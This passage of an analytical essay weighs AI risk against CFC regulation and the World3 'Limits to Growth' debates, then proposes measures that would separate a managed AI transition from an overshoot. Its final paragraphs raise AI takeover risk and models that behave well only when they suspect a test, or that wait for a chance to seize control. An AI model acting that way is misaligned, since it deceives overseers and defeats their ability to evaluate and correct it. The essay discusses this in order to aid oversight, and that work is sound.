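Unlike CFCs, AI has no cheap substitute. A refrigerator with a different coolant still keeps food cold, so most consumers hardly noticed when CFCs were replaced. CFCs were also a small part of DuPont's business, whereas advanced models are most of what OpenAI and Anthropic sell. Narrower AI systems could replace general ones for some tasks, but customers often pay for the same capability that makes a model dangerous.

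AI also lacks a single quantity to limit. The Montreal Protocol multiplies each chemical's tonnage by its power to destroy ozone, which puts them all on one scale, and scientists can check compliance by sampling the air. In 2018 they found that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising for several years. They later traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions then fell. Nobody can measure the danger of AI in this way. The closest substitute is the computing power used in training, but if better algorithms cut the amount needed for a given capability by two-thirds each year, a limit meant to hold capability steady would have to fall just as fast, to a twenty-seventh of its original level after three years.

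There is also less time to respond to AI. Thirteen years passed between the first warning about CFCs and the treaty, enough for about two doublings at the growth rate before 1974. METR's time horizon for AI doubles twice in a little over seven months.

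## How World3's warnings have held up, and what that says about the argument

The warning about CFCs was right, and governments acted on it before most of the damage occurred. *The Limits to Growth* is harder to judge because most of the decline in its scenarios falls in this century, and because critics and defenders have often argued about different models or about forecasts that aren't in the book.

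### Nordhaus and the model before World3

The most famous attack on World3 mainly targeted another model, World2. In 1973 the economist William Nordhaus published a paper, subtitled "measurements without data", on Forrester's book *World Dynamics*, which describes World2. That model was a prototype that Forrester sketched on the flight home from a Club of Rome meeting, according to American Scientist's *Computation and the Human Predicament* (2012). Bardi, a chemist who defends *The Limits to Growth*, notes that Nordhaus's criticism broadly covered that book too.

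Nordhaus complained that "not a single relationship or variable is drawn from actual data". Forrester and two colleagues replied that they had used historical data to set the model's numbers, though not by statistical fitting. Branderhorst's Harvard master's thesis, *Update to Limits to Growth* (2020), sides with Forrester. He and his colleagues did answer the literal charge, but choosing a plausible number for a relationship doesn't test whether the relationship is real.

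World3 has the same weakness. Brian Hayes, who translated it line by line into JavaScript for American Scientist, found more than 400 constants, table entries and starting values, and no statistical analysis of their errors. Of its roughly 150 equations, 33 track stocks and flows, so they have to balance. Births minus deaths, for example, must equal the change in population. The other equations describe influences and could take almost any form. World3 multiplies the effects of food, health services, pollution and crowding on life expectancy, but adding them would have been just as easy and could have produced very different results.

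Nordhaus also mocked Forrester for predicting that the world's material standard of living would peak in 1990, in a passage quoted by MacroBusiness' *Dr Keen* (2020). The prediction was wrong, since industrial output per person was still growing in 2007. But it came from World2, and in World3's standard run the decline starts about 25 years later.

Other critics attacked *The Limits to Growth* for predicting collapse by 2000, but its standard run shows collapse around the middle of this century. Turner (2008), in *A Comparison of the Limits to Growth with Thirty Years of Reality*, found the same error in books, newspapers, teaching materials and a United Nations report.

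### Technology and small changes in the numbers

Hayes considers *Models of Doom* (1973), by a group at the University of Sussex, the most carefully argued rebuttal. *Models of Doom* argues that World3 understates people's ability to invent their way around limits. Branderhorst replies that several scenarios already assumed very optimistic technology. That only partly answers the objection for the 1972 runs, where each improvement happens only once, but in the 1992 version technology keeps improving in response to problems such as pollution.

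The Sussex group also showed that World3 couldn't run backwards in time, but this is a weaker objection. A model of a cooling cup of coffee has the same problem. After a few hours every cup is close to room temperature, so a tiny measurement error leads to a large error in the estimated starting temperature. The model can still predict cooling well. Turner (2014), in *Is Global Collapse Imminent?*, makes a similar defence of World3, and adds that parts of the Sussex book attacked World3's authors personally. Turner is a defender of the model, so this isn't a neutral account of the dispute.

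Vermeulen and De Jongh (1976) made a more serious technical criticism in *Parameter sensitivity of the Limits to Growth world model*. When they changed three numbers in the industrial sector by 10 percent from 1970 onwards, the model's later path changed substantially.

Growth in industrial capital is the small difference between two larger numbers, investment and wear, so a modest error in each can change it a great deal. Suppose investment adds 12 percent to capital each year and wear removes about 7.1 percent, as it would if capital lasted 14 years. Capital then grows by 4.9 percent a year and doubles in 14 years. If investment is a tenth lower and wear a tenth higher, growth drops to 2.9 percent and doubling takes almost 24 years.

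Turner repeated the 10 percent changes and found that they delayed the collapse without preventing it. Industrial output per person stayed constant for decades before it fell. This supports the claim that overshoot is a robust feature of the model. But the critics were right to put little trust in the model's dates, because these changes shifted the collapse by several decades, and that much extra time would matter a great deal to people trying to prevent it.

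### Prices and moving limits

Economists' more basic objection was that World3 has no prices. When a metal becomes scarce, its price rises, so mining companies look for more of it and manufacturers switch to something else. Lofdahl's *On the Confounding of Overshoot and Collapse Predictions by Economic Dynamics* accepts that exploration, innovation and substitution have moved the limits well beyond what early forecasters expected, but notes that clean air, fresh water and farmland are much harder to replace.

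Lofdahl uses a simple model with a fixed food supply to show that more food lets the population grow larger and collapse later. So even someone who understands why the population will collapse can't predict when unless they know the size of the supply. If the supply can grow, the population may not collapse.

Lofdahl's real-world example is the dot-com boom. Barton Biggs of the investment bank Morgan Stanley warned in 1996 that US shares were overvalued. When he debated an optimist in the summer of 1999, the audience voted 180 to 2 against him. Technology shares collapsed the following spring. Biggs was right about the companies' weak finances, but an investor who acted on his 1996 warning would have missed four years of gains. Lofdahl concludes that collapse becomes more likely as growth continues, even as repeated false alarms make people less inclined to expect it.

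This is plausible for a bubble, where prices need ever more new money to support them, but it isn't true of every growing system. If a society finds substitutes faster than it uses up resources, further growth can leave it safer. A warning also becomes hard to test if people keep repeating it after each predicted date proves wrong, so a forecaster should say in advance what evidence would count against it.

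The biologist Paul Ehrlich did make a testable prediction in 1980, when he bet the economist Julian Simon that a basket of five commodities would become more expensive over the next decade. He lost. As Branderhorst points out, Ehrlich would have won over some other decades, and he wasn't one of World3's authors. The bet also concerned only resource scarcity, which is one of several ways growth can end in World3. It was still useful evidence against the idea that growing demand must soon make resources more expensive.

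### Fifty years of data

Researchers have compared World3 with the real world several times. They disagree about which scenario fits best.

| Comparison | Data | Version of the model | Closest match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turner, 2008 | 1970 to 2000 | 1972 | Standard run |
| Turner, 2014 | 1970 to 2010, where available | 1972 | Standard run |
| Branderhorst | Latest available in 2019 | 2004 | Doubled resources, and comprehensive technology |
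| Nebel and colleagues | About 50 years, to the early 2020s | 2004, with new numbers | Between the standard run and doubled resources |

Turner's 2008 comparison covered population, birth and death rates, food, industrial output, services, resources and pollution. By 2000, food per person was within about 5 percent of World3's standard run and industrial output per person within 15 percent. Services were harder to judge because electricity use per person followed the model closely but literacy grew much more slowly than in the model. World population also matched, though partly by luck, because birth and death rates had both fallen faster than in the model and the two errors cancelled out.

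The data fit two other scenarios less well. The stabilised-world scenario, in which people deliberately limit growth, put the population in 2000 about 25 percent too low. The comprehensive-technology scenario put services far too high. Turner could therefore rule out some of the paths in the 1972 book, although people already knew that the world hadn't stopped growing in 1975.

The evidence is weakest for the resource shortage that causes the collapse in the standard run. To calculate how much of the world's energy resources remain, researchers have to estimate how much there was originally, and the choice of estimate affects the result more than forty years of consumption data do. Turner's 2014 data match the standard run with a low estimate of 60,000 exajoules, but they match the comprehensive-technology scenario with a high estimate of 150,000.

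Turner offers some evidence about the mechanism. World3 assumes that extracting resources takes about 5 percent of industrial capital until roughly half of them are gone, and that the share then rises steeply. Oil producers were getting 10 to 20 units of energy for each unit they used in extraction, so extraction used 5 to 10 percent of the energy produced. That is consistent with the model near the halfway point, but it doesn't test the steep rise afterwards. When Turner reduced the capital needed for extraction in the model, collapse came one or two decades later and was more abrupt.

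Branderhorst used the 2004 version of World3 and added human welfare and the ecological footprint, a measure of the land needed to support people's consumption. The thesis found that two runs fitted best, one with twice the standard run's resources and one with comprehensive technology. The journal version, *Update to limits to growth*, came out in 2021 under the author's later name, Gaya Herrington.

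### The recalibrated model

Nebel and colleagues used a computer to adjust 35 of World3's parameters to best fit data on eight variables, from population to the ecological footprint. This reduced the overall error by 18 percent, from 0.332 to 0.272 on their scale, where zero is a perfect fit. In the adjusted model, resource depletion still causes a collapse, some time between 2024 and 2030.

Some of the new numbers are hard to believe. The average delay before pollution does damage rises from 20 years to 116, possibly because the researchers used carbon dioxide to represent all pollution. The fraction of people in the labour force rises from 0.75 to 1.02, although it can't exceed 1. The reported lifetime of industrial capital rises from 2 years to about 15, but World3's documentation already gives 14, so the apparent change may come from a wrong starting value.

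The improvement was also uneven. The errors for industrial output and pollution fell by 40 to 50 percent, but the error for human welfare doubled. With so many adjustable numbers, a closer overall fit doesn't show that each relationship in the model has become more realistic. Nebel and colleagues did get overshoot and collapse from several starting points, which makes the pattern more robust than any particular set of numbers. They warn that the timing of the peak is unreliable, and that the model's relationships are valid only while the curves are still rising.

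About two years later, *A New Calculation of Global Trends. Are we Close to Collapse?* added motor vehicle production to the recalibrated curves. This is a much narrower test, since car production can fall because of a recession, a trade dispute or a change in how people travel. Even a good match would be weak evidence that the world economy as a whole is about to collapse.

### Why a good fit so far proves little

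A model can describe growth accurately and still be wrong about how the growth ends. The table uses Branderhorst's results to show how far each scenario was from the latest data. A minus sign means the scenario was too low.

| | Standard run | Doubled resources | Comprehensive technology | Stabilised world |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population | −6% | −5% | −5% | −11% |
| Birth rate | −18% | −12% | −12% | −24% |
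| Death rate | +12% | +5% | +3% | +9% |
| Food per person | −13% | −12% | −11% | −8% |
| Human welfare | −3% | −1% | 0% | 0% |
| What happens later | Collapse from resource depletion | Collapse from pollution | Milder decline | No decline in welfare |

The doubled-resources and comprehensive-technology runs are almost equally close to the data on every row, though only the doubled-resources run collapses. Data that fit both runs about equally well barely change the odds between them, so a reader who gave the collapse a one-in-three chance before seeing these figures should give it about the same chance afterwards. Branderhorst acknowledges this, noting that the scenarios mostly separate after 2020 and that a few more years of data could reverse the ranking.

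World3 has done worse on the direction of change than on the level, and direction is more informative. The death rate was already rising in all four scenarios, but not in the real world. It did rise in 2020, for the first time since 1964, but that was the year of the Covid-19 pandemic, which World3 doesn't model. The 1972 standard run has industrial output per person falling sharply from about 2015. Nebel and colleagues found that growth in industrial production had slowed by 2023, but they saw no turning point yet.

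The standard run's date for the industrial decline was too early, although its authors never meant such dates as forecasts. If industrial output is still growing strongly after 2030, that will count against the recalibrated version too. A defender could then assume more resources and get a later collapse from pollution. That revision would be reasonable if new resource estimates supported it, but not if the only reason for it was that the collapse had not happened.

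The same difficulty applies to AI. In the worked example of fixed and eroding limits, demand follows the same path for nine periods in both versions. Someone who measured only demand couldn't tell which version they were in until recovery was already much harder in one of them. METR's time horizons are like demand in that example. Their rapid growth supports the claim that capability is growing fast, but we would expect to see it whether the world was heading for catastrophe or safety capacity was keeping up.

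### The population curve that reached infinity

A much simpler forecast has now passed its date. The curve that von Foerster, Mora and Amiot fitted to world population in 1960 had roughly this form:

N(t) = C/(t* − t)

N is population, C is a constant and t* is the date when the curve becomes infinite, 13 November 2026. The growth rate is 1/(t* − t), so it rises from about 1.8 percent a year with 57 years left to 10 percent with ten years left. Each doubling takes half the remaining time. A curve of this kind passing through the 1970 population of about 3.7 billion reaches 7.4 billion in 1998 and 14.8 billion in 2012. The actual population reached 7 billion around 2011 and 8 billion in 2022.

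Population growth slowed because people had fewer children. Turner's data show that birth and death rates both fell quickly after 1970, but the death rate then levelled off while the birth rate kept falling, which narrowed the gap between them, the growth rate. In 2008 Turner estimated that the two rates might meet around 2030, give or take a decade. No global famine or plague caused the slowdown, and population didn't have to pass a limit first.

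The curve could not represent this change because it was based on the assumption that a larger population would always grow faster. World3 does include it. In the model, people want smaller families as they become richer, and better health and education services also lower the birth rate. A model that includes the right causes can therefore predict a change that a fitted curve would miss.

The model of automated AI research belongs to the same mathematical family as the population curve, and its dates are also sensitive to its assumptions. Li and colleagues calculate that if the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the runaway comes after 19 months. If 4.5 months is instead the doubling time implied by the initial growth rate, which rises during the first doubling, the runaway comes after 16.7 months. They also show that when improvements arrive at random, the uncertainty about the remaining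 time doesn't shrink as a proportion of that time, even halfway to the runaway.

The peaceful end of the population trend gives only limited comfort about AI. Population growth slowed without anyone having to enforce it because parents had their own reasons to want fewer children. AI developers, by contrast, usually gain from going faster, and one that slows down may lose customers to a rival. The growth of AI research could still slow for other reasons, such as a shortage of computing power for experiments, but that claim would need evidence about AI rather than the history of population.

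### What past false alarms say about AI

People who doubt warnings about AI can point to Ehrlich's lost bet and to the reputation of *The Limits to Growth*. Jonah Sinick at first counted the book's supposed failure as evidence against MIRI, but withdrew most of the criticism after reading the book. Matthew Butterick, by contrast, treats it as part of a serious tradition that critics of AI warnings overlook.

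A record of false alarms is some evidence against the next warning. Suppose someone has heard 20 warnings of global catastrophe, all of them wrong, and knows nothing else about the next one. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard way to estimate the chance of something that has never happened, gives the next warning a 1 in 22 chance of being right, or about 4.5 percent. That is low enough to justify scepticism, but far too high to ignore if the warning is about human extinction. The estimate assumes that the new warning resembles the old ones, which is the main point in dispute.

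There are two reasons to be careful with such a record. First, nobody would be left to record a correct prediction of human extinction, so any extinction warning that people can look back on was bound to be a false alarm or a near miss. Second, some warnings fail to come true because people act on them, a point Lofdahl makes about forecasts of environmental limits. For example, the ozone layer survived because people acted on the warning about CFCs, so its survival doesn't make that warning a false alarm.

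Shortages of resources and of safety capacity also work differently. A copper shortage raises the price of copper, which rewards anyone who finds more. This effect made many predictions of scarcity wrong, but it works only weakly for AI because a shortage of safety capacity has no comparable price. Past resource forecasts are therefore a poor guide to whether AI developers will correct a safety problem in time. This doesn't show that they will fail, since they can also choose to slow down.

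A few years without an AI takeover won't settle how high the risk is. Suppose someone thinks an annual takeover risk of 10 percent, Paul Christiano's estimate for the next year, is as likely to be right as one of 0.1 percent. They should still give the higher figure a 47 percent chance of being right after one year without a takeover, 37 percent after five, and 26 percent after ten. This assumes that the risk stays constant, which is unlikely if AI capability keeps growing, so people need evidence other than the absence of disaster.

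### What would separate overshoot from a managed transition

It helps to define collapse before it happens. *Evaluating 'overshoot and collapse' futures* (Slaughter 2010) quotes a definition of global collapse from Jørgen Randers, who co-wrote *The Limits to Growth*. At least a billion people would have to lose at least half of something they hold dear within 20 years. Slaughter thinks this greatly understates what is likely to happen, but the numbers let people check whether a collapse has occurred.

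For AI, people need signs that appear earlier. Slaughter also quotes the 1992 book's warning that a society will overshoot if it judges a stock only by whether any is left, and not by how healthy it is and how fast it is being renewed. The equivalent mistake in AI would be to judge safety by whether today's products seem to work. The table lists some better measures, based on the earlier analysis of limits, delays and erosion.

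| What to measure | In a managed transition | In an overshoot |
|---|---|---|
| Training environments and models waiting for safety checks | The backlog stays small, or developers slow down until it clears | The backlog grows while development continues |
| Time from the first sign of a serious problem to a fix across the industry | Gets shorter as capability doubles faster | Stays the same or gets longer |
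| Who first discovers serious failures | Developers, before anyone is harmed | Outsiders, after an incident |
| What developers do at their own danger thresholds | Wait until safeguards are ready | Weaken the threshold or carry on |
| How models behave in tests and in real use | About the same | Increasingly different |
| How well overseers work without AI assistance | Holds steady in regular drills | Declines |

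Hutchinson's equation gives a rough target for the response time. In the equation, a population passes its limit if the delay is longer than about 0.53 doubling times. If capability doubles every 110 days and the ceiling stays fixed, the whole response has to take less than about 58 days. The White House accord's deadline for minimum standards is 124 days after the accord itself. The target would be looser if safety capacity were also growing, but if nothing slowed development before the ceiling, there might be no safe delay at all.

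The evidence from 2026 is mixed. Anthropic froze changes to its training environments while it dealt with a backlog of checks, as we would expect in a managed transition. OpenAI paused some training when its Astra system may have reached a critical threshold, but it also began rewriting the framework that contains the threshold. The rewrite is a good sign only if the new rules are stricter and OpenAI keeps to them when a rival is ahead.

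Several measures getting worse together for a year, while developers carried on at full speed, would be strong evidence of an overshoot. A single bad result wouldn't be enough, since a company might have a backlog for a month because an employee left. Researchers could test whether safety capacity was also eroding by looking at what happened after a slowdown. Capacity was probably intact if the backlog cleared and overseers regained their skills, but if the measures kept getting worse while capability was held steady, the damage had begun to sustain itself.

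Comparing how models behave in tests and in real use matters most, because many of the other measures depend on it. A company can clear its backlog and respect every threshold on paper while its models behave well only when they suspect a test. Even a close match would be limited reassurance against a sudden takeover, since a system waiting for a chance to win might behave well in both settings until then.
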